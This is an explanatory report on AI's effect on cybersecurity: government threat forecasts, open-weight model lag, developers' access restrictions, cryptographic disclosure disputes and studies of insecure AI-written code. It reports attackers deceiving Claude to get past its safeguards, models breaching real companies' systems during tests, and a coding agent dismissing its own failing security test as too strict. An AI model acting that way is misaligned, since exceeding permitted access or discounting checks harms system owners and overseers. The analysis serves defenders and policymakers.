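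Many of the reports come from companies that benefit from publishing them. An AI developer that describes a sophisticated attack also advertises how capable its model is and how well its staff detect misuse. Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 ends by recommending AI for defence. Security companies sell protection against the attacks they describe. Other companies can search for the traces listed in Anthropic's September report, but they cannot see the conversations from which Anthropic judged how much the model did. The National (2026) quoted a social media user who complained that nobody can verify Anthropic's claims, which is too sweeping as a description of that report. Organisations also have reasons to keep quiet about attacks. Few AI developers want to announce that their products helped spies, and the Commission waited four weeks to confirm that it had been attacked.

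Government agencies have no product to sell, but they are not fully independent sources. The FBI's alert relies heavily on research by private companies, including for its count of exposed installations. The ConnectWise attack appears in both the alert and Microsoft's findings. A tally of published reports would therefore count some attacks twice, and it would miss those that were never reported.

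In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, although nobody had meant to attack those systems. Martin reports that most of the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. Google said that its Gemini model had breached three companies. In a test case described by AISI, the testers had not restricted the agents' access to the open internet, and ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, notes that human review and good security practice were critical in limiting the damage. The owner of an affected system might reasonably record such an event as an AI-driven attack.

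## What government threat assessments say about timing

Governments publish threat assessments partly to help organisations judge how long they have to prepare, since reports of past attacks are of little help with this. The NCSC has published three about AI, in January 2024, May 2025 and autumn 2026, each looking about two years ahead. It issued a further warning on 1 December 2026, when AISI announced that two models had taken over Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network.

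### How an assessment is made

An intelligence assessment is a judgement about what is happening or is likely to happen, based on incomplete and often secret evidence. The NCSC's analysts combine classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and public sources, and they consult experts in government, industry and other countries. The May 2025 assessment was originally secret. According to Tech Monitor, the minister Pat McFadden announced its declassification at an NCSC conference. Outsiders still cannot see the intelligence behind it, so they can best judge it by comparing it with later events.

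That comparison would be hopeless if every analyst meant something different by "likely". British intelligence analysts therefore share a scale, the probability yardstick, which gives each term a range:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–75% |
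| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

Some of these terms are easy to misread. "Realistic possibility" means slightly less likely than not. If analysts are well calibrated, about three in ten of the events they call "unlikely" will happen, so one such event happening does not prove them wrong. American intelligence agencies use a different scale, on which "unlikely" covers anything from 20% to 45%.

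The yardstick measures how likely a statement is to be true, not how large the effect will be. In January 2024 the NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly increase the volume" of cyber attacks over the next two years. Any rise, whether 1% or tenfold, would have made that true. Many of the agency's most confident judgements also leave out the size of the effect, so they are unlikely to be wrong but are difficult to use for planning.

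### What the NCSC has forecast

The third assessment, the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, covers the period to 2028, as do the main AI forecasts in the annual review that the agency published on 3 November 2026. The NCSC's December warning is a blog post by Peter Haigh, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the post's main judgements, including that it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks. "Possible" is not a term on the yardstick, so that judgement has no definite probability range.

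| | January 2024 (to 2025) | May 2025 (to 2027) | 2026 forecasts (to 2028) | 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | More advanced uses of AI unlikely before 2025 | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely | AI highly likely to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency | Latest models could perhaps compromise some company networks |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | AI likely to help, mainly people who are already capable | Highly likely to improve skilled attackers' use of zero-days; almost certain to improve use of known flaws | Likely use against known flaws in old technology, at scale | Models found and carried out a complex attack |
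| Who gains access | Advanced uses highly likely to need expertise, data and money | Highly likely to spread to more state and non-state attackers | China, Russia and other states highly likely to use AI routinely | Comparable ability likely in open-weight models during 2027 |
| Critical infrastructure | No separate judgement | Realistic possibility of critical systems becoming more vulnerable, if defences lag | AI-powered malware highly likely in a ransomware attack | Warning addressed to all organisations |

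In 2024 the NCSC thought of AI mainly as help with particular tasks. It graded the expected uplift in five activities for three classes of attacker. It expected novices to gain most in phishing and obtaining passwords, and nothing in moving through a network after getting in. Even the most capable states would gain only minimally at that stage. By May 2025 the agency was considering whether AI could carry out a whole attack, and in December 2026 it was discussing which real networks a model might take over. It cautioned that the Zero Energy result was not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today", and it thought such attacks would probably be detectable.

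The NCSC's view of who could find zero-days also changed. In January 2024 it treated good training data as the main barrier, and saw a realistic possibility that some states had enough malware to train a specialised model. In May 2025 it still tied better zero-day discovery to skilled groups that could adapt a model or build their own. The forecast about old technology comes from a June 2026 speech by the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, covered in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. It concerns flaws that already have fixes, which attackers can exploit without finding new ones.

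The NCSC's forecasts for critical infrastructure, such as power and hospitals, became more specific between 2025 and 2026. In 2025 it gave a probability of just under 50% that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, assuming defences did not keep up. In 2026 it gave a probability of 80–90% for a particular kind of attack. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is for systems becoming more vulnerable and the second is for someone exploiting that vulnerability.

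Hostile states had already attempted such attacks. The UK and EU blamed Russia's security service for a December 2025 attack on Poland's energy grid that could have cut off power to 500,000 people had it succeeded (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). The NCSC considered China the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure, and judged it highly likely that China intended to do so. The agency is also concerned that operators who install AI in their own infrastructure give attackers more to attack (Woollacott, 2026, *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*).

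"By 2028" could mean the beginning of that year or the end. The headline of the NCSC press notice *Cyber chief* puts the attacks on infrastructure "within two years", which suggests late 2028. If the risk were constant, an 80–90% probability of such an attack over two years would imply a 55–68% chance in the first year. Attackers' tools are improving, so the chance is probably lower in the first year and higher in the second, but an attack could still come in 2027.

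It is also unclear what would count as "AI-powered malware". The term could mean malware that queries an AI model while it runs, as the Nx releases did in August 2025, or ordinary malware that a criminal wrote with a chatbot's help. If the second kind counts, the forecast could come true soon without showing much about what AI had added.

### The Five Eyes and other governments

The Five Eyes are the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. On 22 June 2026 the heads of their cyber security agencies issued *The AI shift in cyber risk*, a joint statement addressed to organisations' leaders. Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026) describes such joint statements as rare. The agencies expected AI to transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (quoted in Martin).

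The Five Eyes agencies were describing a general change in what attackers and defenders can do, whereas the NCSC's later forecast for 2028 was about a particular harm. A country could go through the change within months and suffer the harm a year or two later, so the two are compatible even though the agencies' statement looks much more urgent. The statement is harder to check because the agencies did not define the transformation, and Martin wrote in September that its nature remained unclear. Martin also notes similar warnings from outside the alliance, by the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system for the G20, and by China's top intelligence official.

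By early December, five and a half months after the statement, some evidence supported it. Software makers had issued patches at record rates, the NCSC had reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, and models had solved Zero Energy. But if "transform" means that defenders already face a different kind of attack, the evidence is against the statement, because the NCSC found attackers exploiting the same weaknesses as before.

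Other members of the alliance had issued their own warnings. Australia warned in May that hostile groups might be close behind the best models. NCSC New Zealand expected attackers to exploit newly discovered flaws faster and on a larger scale than ever before, but gave no date.

In the US, the FBI and the cyber security agency CISA have concentrated on attacks already under way, and their alerts in November and December were closer to incident reports than to forecasts. CISA believed that AI had changed the speed and scale of attacks but not their techniques, a view close to the EU's. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models and has measured how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. That lag affects how soon more attackers could have powerful tools.

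The agencies agree on the direction of change, and their assessments differ mostly in the subjects they cover. Only the NCSC has given a defined probability and a date for a specific kind of attack.

### How the forecasts have done

The most specific of the older forecasts is from May 2025, when the NCSC judged that the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" was unlikely to 2027. To contradict it, an attack would have to run without human direction, cover every stage and involve advanced techniques. The evidence described in earlier sections meets some of these conditions but never all of them:

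| Evidence | Ran without human direction? | Covered the whole attack? | Advanced? | Real target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude Code, September 2025 | No, people chose targets and approved important steps | Largely | Mostly ordinary tools | Yes |
| RAND's challenges, repeated with an agent in 2026 | Almost | Yes | Set for people below expert level | No |
| Zero Energy, November 2026 | Yes | No, the models began with an unintended foothold and stopped at administrator control | Yes | No |
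| Attacks with Artex since August 2026 | Unclear | Some ended in theft of data | No new weaknesses | Yes |

Zero Energy is the strongest evidence against the forecast, though Zorz points out that the models' objective was narrow. Real intruders usually want to steal something or cause damage, and they have to avoid being caught until they have done it. In Booz Allen's test, Mythos broke in from outside, which is closer to a real intrusion, but that network was also simulated.

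The forecast still holds for real attacks that have become public, although an automated attack by a skilled state might go unnoticed, or investigators might not realise that no person was directing it. The forecast was too cautious about what models would be able to do. The NCSC added that skilled attackers would "need to remain in the loop", but this is no longer true when the target is a small, unmonitored network and the attacker has a model like GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards.

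The NCSC allowed a 25–35% chance that its forecast was wrong, and described technical surprise as likely in the same document. "To 2027" is also ambiguous. If it means the start of that year, the forecast period ends in less than a month. If it includes the whole year, the forecast must still hold when the NCSC now expects much stronger open-weight models.

Other NCSC judgements from May 2025 have been more accurate. The agency expected skilled criminals to adapt "AI-enabled commercial penetration testing tools" and sell their use as a service. Attackers did take up a testing tool, Artex, though they could download it rather than buy it as a service. The NCSC also expected AI to shorten the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation. The rapid attacks using Copy Fail and Anthropic's tests on newly patched software both support that judgement.

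The NCSC expected too few attackers to benefit from AI. It thought that in the near term only highly capable states would be able to use AI to its full potential in advanced operations. By September 2026 Anthropic was reporting largely autonomous attacks by every class of attacker it had investigated. The group with two undergraduates used a commercial model to search for zero-days and did not need to build its own. Those attacks may not have been "advanced" in the NCSC's sense. But the agency had expected better zero-day discovery to come from specialised models, and general programming ability turned out to be enough.

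The NCSC's main mistake in January 2024 was to assume there would be no major breakthrough in AI, though it noted that one could change its conclusions about exploits. Its forecast that AI would greatly improve phishing fits an experiment in which fully automated emails did as well as those written by experts. Its forecast that AI would give minimal help in moving through networks looks doubtful, because Claude did some of that work for an espionage group in September 2025, within the two years the forecast covered, though nobody knows how well the group would have done without it.

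The 2024 assessment also listed an increase in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks as a sign that attackers had learned to use AI well. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to 31 August 2026 and rated 80 of them nationally significant. Constantin reports that most successful attacks still relied on familiar methods, and that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways, such as phishing or the misuse of valid accounts. These figures end just before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the agency noticed from September, so they cannot show whether the predicted increase has begun. A later increase would not be clear evidence either, because attacks can increase for reasons unrelated to AI.

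### When open-weight models might catch up

The most practically important forecast in the NCSC's December post is that during 2027, open-weight models will likely gain abilities comparable to those shown on Zero Energy. Attackers could then use such abilities without having to get past OpenAI's safeguards. The NCSC based the forecast on AISI's work, which it took to suggest that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to six months.

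With a lag of four to six months from GPT-6.2 Astra's release in November 2026, an equivalent would arrive between March and May 2027. The forecast holds for any lag up to about 13 months, so the NCSC could have got the lag wrong by a factor of two and still been right about the year.

That margin matters because the measurements disagree:

| Measured by | Open-weight model | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
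| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Single tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Single tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | The Last Ones | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Many abilities combined | About 8 months |

AISI measures the lag by finding an earlier closed model that performed about as well and counting the months between the two releases. It considers its results on simulated networks weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. But those results may be more relevant to long attacks, in which a model has to keep planning and recovering from mistakes. The eight-month lag in CAISI (2026) is for overall ability, not just cyberattacks.

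General impressions of a model can also be a poor guide to its cyber abilities. When GLM-5.2 appeared in June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that it could match models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at working as an agent, but CAISI then found that it had weaker cyber abilities than Opus 4.8. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

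The most doubtful of the NCSC's several assumptions is that the lag between closed and open-weight models will stay roughly the same. AISI's comparisons used closed models released before the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026, so the lag may be different now. If it is still four to seven months, an open-weight model should match Mythos Preview between August and November. An open-weight model that finished The Last Ones in that period, as Mythos Preview did earlier, would be good evidence that the lag had stayed roughly the same.

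The difference in ability that a lag in months represents also depends on how fast models are improving. AISI's estimates allow a rough calculation. In 2025 the best models' time horizon, the length of task they can usually complete, was doubling every eight months. A lag of 6 to 10 months then meant that the best closed models could handle tasks about 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as open-weight models could. With the later doubling time of 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months means tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. The lag therefore got shorter without the gap in ability narrowing, because the best closed models had started to improve faster.

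The forecast also depends on somebody continuing to publish the parameters of models this capable. Chinese companies made both models that AISI tested. Those companies could keep a stronger model private, or their government could require them to. A delay of a few months would make little difference to the forecast, but a lasting change of policy would make it wrong.

Finally, an attacker has to be able to run the model, which can be cheap. The same kind of AISI test run cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra might need far more computing power, though criminals could rent that power or steal access to it. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them, which would make the true lag a little shorter.

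Organisations are also at risk before an open-weight equivalent is released. In its November post, the NCSC said that attackers were already combining their tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", as Martin reported. The resellers sell unauthorised access to commercial models, so their customers do not have to wait until 2027, though they may still face the developer's safeguards.

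### Too strong or too late

The best argument that officials have exaggerated is that, more than four months after the Five Eyes statement, observers had not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of new flaws. Bruce Schneier and curl's Daniel Stenberg have also doubted that Mythos was a leap in ability, but they were responding to Anthropic's claims, not the governments' warnings. Their objections apply less to the December post, because AISI is independent of the developers and had run its own test.

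A slow initial rise in attacks would not refute the warnings, because criminals take time to adopt new tools. But if attacks are still no more common or damaging in late 2027, even with powerful open-weight models available, the sceptics will have been right about something important.

The NCSC's statements differ on whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. David Chismon, one of its chief technology officers, argued in September that AI would help attackers more, at least in the short term, because autonomous defences were not yet dependable. In its annual review, the agency expected the "structural advantage" to remain with defenders, who can monitor and change their own systems, though Martin notes its caveat that this advantage "is not a given". The two views are compatible if attackers benefit first and defenders catch up, but neither statement gives a date for that change, which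 organisations need when deciding what to spend next year.

The dates of the warnings support the argument that they come too late. Attackers had used Artex since at least August, but the FBI issued its alert in mid-November, and the NCSC published its advice on such tools eleven days later. The NCSC's May 2025 assessment was only four months old when the espionage group began showing how much of an attack a model could do. In December 2026 the NCSC told organisations that any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was likely out of date, which would include its own May 2025 assessment.

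An older complaint is that governments have been slow to act on what they already knew. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, wrote in 2025 that people knew how to build secure products but commercial incentives to do so were too weak. The agency called for a new policy agenda that year, after efforts to deal with insecure technology had stalled. The UK government did not reveal plans to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches caused by insecure products until its autumn 2026 budget. In the US, Axios reported in June that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations, in the same week that the Five Eyes agencies urged others to act quickly.

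## Restricting access to capable models and disclosing what they find

While governments were issuing warnings, AI companies were deciding who could use their most capable models. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse requests, watch for misuse, check customers' identities, ban customers, or limit access to defenders it has chosen. It loses these options once it publishes the model's parameters.

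### What safeguards can and cannot stop

Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and many add classifiers, separate programs that look for dangerous requests and block them. These safeguards stop some people who are open about what they want and slow others down. But a program's maintainer and a criminal may both ask a model to find flaws in the same code, and the request doesn't reliably show who sent it. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign lied to Claude about the purpose of the work.

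Making a classifier stricter also blocks more defenders. Suppose a model receives a million security requests, 1,000 of them malicious, and its classifier blocks 95% of the malicious ones and 2% of the rest. It would stop 950 malicious requests and nearly 20,000 legitimate ones. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that, as far as it knew, no developer yet had safeguards good enough to release a model like Claude Mythos Preview to everyone.

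Monitoring can catch misuse that a single request does not reveal, because staff can look at an account's activity over days or weeks. But it often detects misuse too late to protect the first victims, and it works only if the developer can see what customers do. Some business customers arrange for the developer to keep no record of their use. VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* notes that OpenAI may place extra limits on its security model in such cases.

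A banned user may open another account or, like the hacktivist in Anthropic's September report, use access stolen from a legitimate customer. Identity checks make new accounts harder to get and give investigators a name, but they do little against someone with a stolen identity or against a real security professional who also commits crimes.

Restricting a model to vetted organisations gives the developer far fewer users to watch. Someone could still steal the model, an insider at an approved organisation could misuse it, or another company could release one that is equally capable.

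### Who got access to Mythos

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 with eleven partners, most of them large technology companies. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. These mattered because the model was expensive, at $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written.

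In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements. Power, water, healthcare and communications were better represented in this group. Many of the new organisations maintained software that others relied on, and Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The roughly 200 organisations admitted by June would be 0.2% of that group even if it numbered only 100,000.

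Anthropic planned to let more organisations use models of this class for specific defensive tasks through its Cyber Verification Program. After the release of Claude Mythos 5, it also promised to widen access gradually through a "trusted access program", according to *Defense at the pace threats now demand*. Defenders without Mythos could use Claude Security, a scanning product based on the company's public models, and verified professionals could ask for looser safeguards on its Opus models.

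### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI started with a more open system, Trusted Access for Cyber, which it launched in February 2026 with automated identity checks. It later added higher tiers for people willing to prove that they work in cyber defence. Individuals can apply for themselves and companies for their teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

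Approved users of GPT-5.5 get fewer refusals from the classifiers when doing authorised security work, but they still may not steal data, create or deploy malware, or test systems without permission. This approach makes sense in terms of the invented example above, because if vetting removes most attackers from a group of users, a classifier can be more lenient with that group without letting many malicious requests through. OpenAI also offered $10 million in credits to teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

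OpenAI was more selective with specialised models. It first released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security tasks, to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. In September, OpenAI said it would release its Astra model broadly but at first limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported.

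Through another scheme, Daybreak, OpenAI asks vetted businesses and security professionals to provide extra identification and explain how they will use the models. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says these checks will not prevent all misuse.

### Does a head start help?

The case for restriction is that it gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies signed an open letter warning of "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

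One objection is that the head start is short. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on one of AISI's simulated networks within weeks, and open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four to eight months. A few months can still be very useful to an organisation that acts quickly, as Mozilla did with Firefox. They are much less useful to the many open-source projects that were still struggling to patch the flaws Anthropic had reported, because finding flaws in that time only makes users safer if maintainers can also fix them.

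The RUSI commentary compares AI tools with the hacking tools that became widely available in the 2000s, which both attackers and serious defenders adopted. On this view, the danger is greatest during the transition, before defenders have caught up. That supports restricting access temporarily, but it also means that defenders outside the programme lack the best tools during the most dangerous months.

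Excluding small organisations does less harm than it appears to, because a dentist's practice benefits when Microsoft fixes Windows, even if the practice has no access to Mythos. Public models can also do much of the defensive work. In Anthropic's tests on patched Firefox flaws, the publicly available Opus 4.8 triggered almost as many of the flaws as Mythos Preview did, but wrote far fewer working exploits. If the same pattern holds for finding unknown flaws, restriction withholds more from attackers than from defenders. It still leaves a gap for small companies with custom software, because no Glasswing partner is going to check that software.

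The RUSI commentary warns that a country relying on foreign models could lose access because of a company's policies or prices, or another government's export controls. The worry is realistic, since the US government later used export controls to order a halt to all use of two Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Anthropic announced. Using a foreign model may also mean handing over sensitive source code. The commentary suggests that Britain use the best commercial models for most work and models under its own control for the most sensitive work. A British-run platform could switch between models if a supplier became unreliable. The most sensitive systems might then get weaker tools, though.

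Restricting access also raises the question of why private companies should decide whom to protect first. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, which gave them reasons to favour large customers and to avoid a scandal. Anthropic has partly answered this by proposing more power for governments, including binding obligations on frontier developers, itself among them, and authority to block dangerous releases.

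The US government already seems to have some of that power in practice, so companies are not deciding alone. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. But an intelligence agency's secret decisions are even harder for outsiders to challenge than a company's, and the agency is unlikely to give much weight to a hospital in another country.

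### HAWK, an easy case for disclosure

Developers who restrict a model still have to decide what to do with the flaws it finds. For an ordinary software flaw, the finder and the software's maker can agree on the usual embargo. An embargo works poorly for cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it, because a weakness in the mathematics can affect every program that uses it, and replacing a widely used method takes years. Anyone who records encrypted messages during that time may be able to read them later.

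These difficulties did not arise in the first prominent case, which involved HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. Digital signatures let a computer check that a message or website is authentic. HAWK's designers had submitted it to the US standards body NIST, which was looking for methods that would withstand quantum computers. A powerful enough quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could break most of the signature methods now in use.

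HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Mythos Preview found a way to halve its effective key strength in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says the company told HAWK's designers about the weakness in June, shared advance copies with the US government and industry partners, and published on 28 July. The designers confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK the next day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

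Nobody was using HAWK to protect anything, so publication put no one at risk. It may also have kept NIST from approving a weaker design than it thought it had. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could not be a better time for AI to become good at this work, because the world was still choosing its new standards.

Checking such discoveries can take longer than making them. Alongside the HAWK result, Anthropic published a second one, on a deliberately weakened version of a common encryption method. The model found it in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was right. This gives developers a reason to check a model's finding before announcing it. Anthropic also asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness in a system people were using, and said academics, governments and industry would have to answer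 together.

### The dispute of December 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic were each testing unreleased models when they discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. Both companies told the US government. On 2 December, the NSA called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, new methods designed to withstand quantum computers. PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reports that the agency cited recent discoveries by AI companies affecting some systems in current use.

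The next day, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal's (2026) summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, any further work was to go to a small team that coordinated with the agency. Faisal also cites a report that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff in mid-November to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions could break cryptography.

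It is unclear exactly what the NSA asked for and who complied. A Reuters report, carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two unnamed sources who said Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all paused at the agency's request. VandeHei also reports a request but could not establish whether every company had followed it. According to Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026), the NSA disputed these reports on 8 December. Several news organisations reported a pause, so there was probably some restriction on the work, but the evidence for its terms comes from anonymous sources.

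On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI that did not mention a pause. The companies said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They were also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both planned to move their systems to the post-quantum standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

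The companies and the government did not say which methods were affected or how badly. Withholding these details makes it harder for an attacker to repeat the discovery, but it left the public to guess. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes increasingly dire speculation that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Some people also confused the secret findings with separate, theoretical work on post-quantum methods that Anthropic had published on 30 November. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. By the weekend, an American official had told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (*The world is not ending*, 2026) that people did not need to hoard food.

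The government and the companies could have prevented some of this by saying in their first announcement that there were two separate sets of findings, and that the secret ones did not affect the new standards. This would not have given away any mathematics.

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, agrees that researchers should be careful about what they disclose, but distinguishes this from slowing the research itself (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). People trust a cryptographic method because experts have repeatedly tried and failed to break it, and stopping American laboratories from trying would not stop anyone else. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument does not depend on this commercial interest.

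The best reply is that the research can itself help an adversary, because its results can be stolen once they exist. VandeHei reports that US intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also accepted that the government should decide how such work proceeds and who sees the results.

The strength of this argument depends on how soon others would make the same discoveries. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese AI was only 90 days behind. If the estimates are right, and Chinese laboratories kept working on the problem, a two-month pause would use up about two thirds of the American lead.

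According to the same report, the NSA was considering going further and had shared proposed rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and give the agency a first look at important findings. Some foreign cryptographers feared that the US would classify their research and then forbid them to read it. The security expert Christopher Soghoian expected the effort to fail because foreign companies would carry on regardless. In the 1990s, the US government had tried and ultimately failed to control the use and export of strong encryption.

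Goldwasser has the stronger case on research, provided the companies can keep their results secure. Governments are asking the world to move to new cryptographic standards, and a long pause would keep researchers from testing those standards with some of the most capable tools before everyone depends on them.

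## Why AI systems write insecure code and how often

Safeguards and access limits work against people who misuse a model, but they don't protect a programmer who asks a model for ordinary software and gets flawed code.

Suppose a school wants a web page where parents can read their child's report. A model writes a function that takes a report number and displays that report. Parents who try the page see the right report, and the function passes its tests. But the function never checks that the person asking is the child's parent, so anyone who enters a different number can read another child's report.

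The model may have left out the check because it was trained on similar programs that lacked it, because the school didn't ask for it, or because it had no information about whether another part of the site already did the checking. If the tests covered only parents opening their own child's report, they could not have revealed the problem.

### Causes

Models learn to program largely from public code, some of which is insecure. According to Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), models wrote secure code in 62% of Python tasks but only 29% of Java tasks. Veracode, which sells code scanning, suspects that models have learned too much from old Java programs that predate modern security practice. That is plausible, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Old programs often build database commands out of whatever a user types in, which can let an attacker read or change the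 database. Models avoided this mistake, called SQL injection, in 82% of tasks, so they can evidently learn a safe habit despite the many bad examples in public code.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence of copying. Coding agents rewrote parts of real projects that had once contained a vulnerability, and security experts examined 20 failed attempts by each of six models. GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the project's original code from memory, including the flaw, and Claude Fable 5 copied word for word more than any other model. Such copying is probably less common in new projects, which have no original code to remember.

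A library's design can prevent security mistakes in the programs that use it. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on tasks that included checking the digital signature on a token. Of the programs that worked, 73% of those in Go were insecure, compared with 4% of those in Python. The Python library requires a program to name the signature method it will accept before reading a token, so almost every program named one.

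Another cause is that people rarely mention security when they ask for code. Wu and colleagues built 450 tasks from 150 vulnerabilities, and every task described only what the code should do. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked and whether an attack on it succeeded. The agents' code worked in 74–91% of tasks, but even the best model, Claude Fable 5, wrote working, secure code in only 25.1%. When the researchers added one sentence asking for secure code, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, so the missing request explains a large part of the problem but not all of it. Kimi-K3 tended to treat the description as a complete list of requirements. When its own tests exposed a security problem, it sometimes dismissed the test as too strict.

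Some checks also depend on facts about the surrounding system that the model does not have. In the same benchmark, the six models together succeeded in 34.3% of attempts at tasks involving memory errors, where the missing check usually belongs in the code being written. They succeeded in one of 144 attempts at tasks about exposing private information, where a model has to work out, without being told, who should be allowed to see which data.

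Showing the model more of the system does not always help, because the existing code may be insecure too. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested this in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), using 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects. In each pair, the model had to write the same piece of code, but similar code elsewhere in the project was safer in one version than in the other. With the less safe version, the share of attempts that avoided the flaw fell by an average of 35 percentage points across five models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%.

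When the researchers asked three of the agents to explain their flawed code, their explanation in 76.5% of cases was that they had followed another part of the project with a similar flaw. These explanations may be wrong, but the experiment does not depend on them, because only the surrounding code differed between the two versions. The researchers had edited that code to create the difference, so the effect may be smaller in an ordinary project with a mixture of secure and insecure examples. The effect was much smaller when the agents were writing a separate web application and did not need the existing code. Insecure applications in neighbouring folders lowered the success rate by 3.4 points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4.

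Lack of knowledge is probably not the main reason AI systems write insecure code. In *SoK*, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked four AI systems 6,382 questions about secure programming, and the systems' average scores ranged from 86% to 97%. Two of the four, ordinary models without special security training, often failed to apply what they knew, writing working, secure code in only 41% and 61% of short programming tasks.

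One likely reason is that developers train and compare models mainly on whether their code works. Ordinary tests still pass when a security check is missing, so including one does not raise a model's score. The evidence is mostly indirect, because none of these studies changed how a frontier model was rewarded in training and then measured the effect. But the explanation fits a regression that Santos de Moura and colleagues found in the newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek. For one task, older models had written a plain text search, while the newer ones wrote a more flexible search that an attacker could use to overload the computer.

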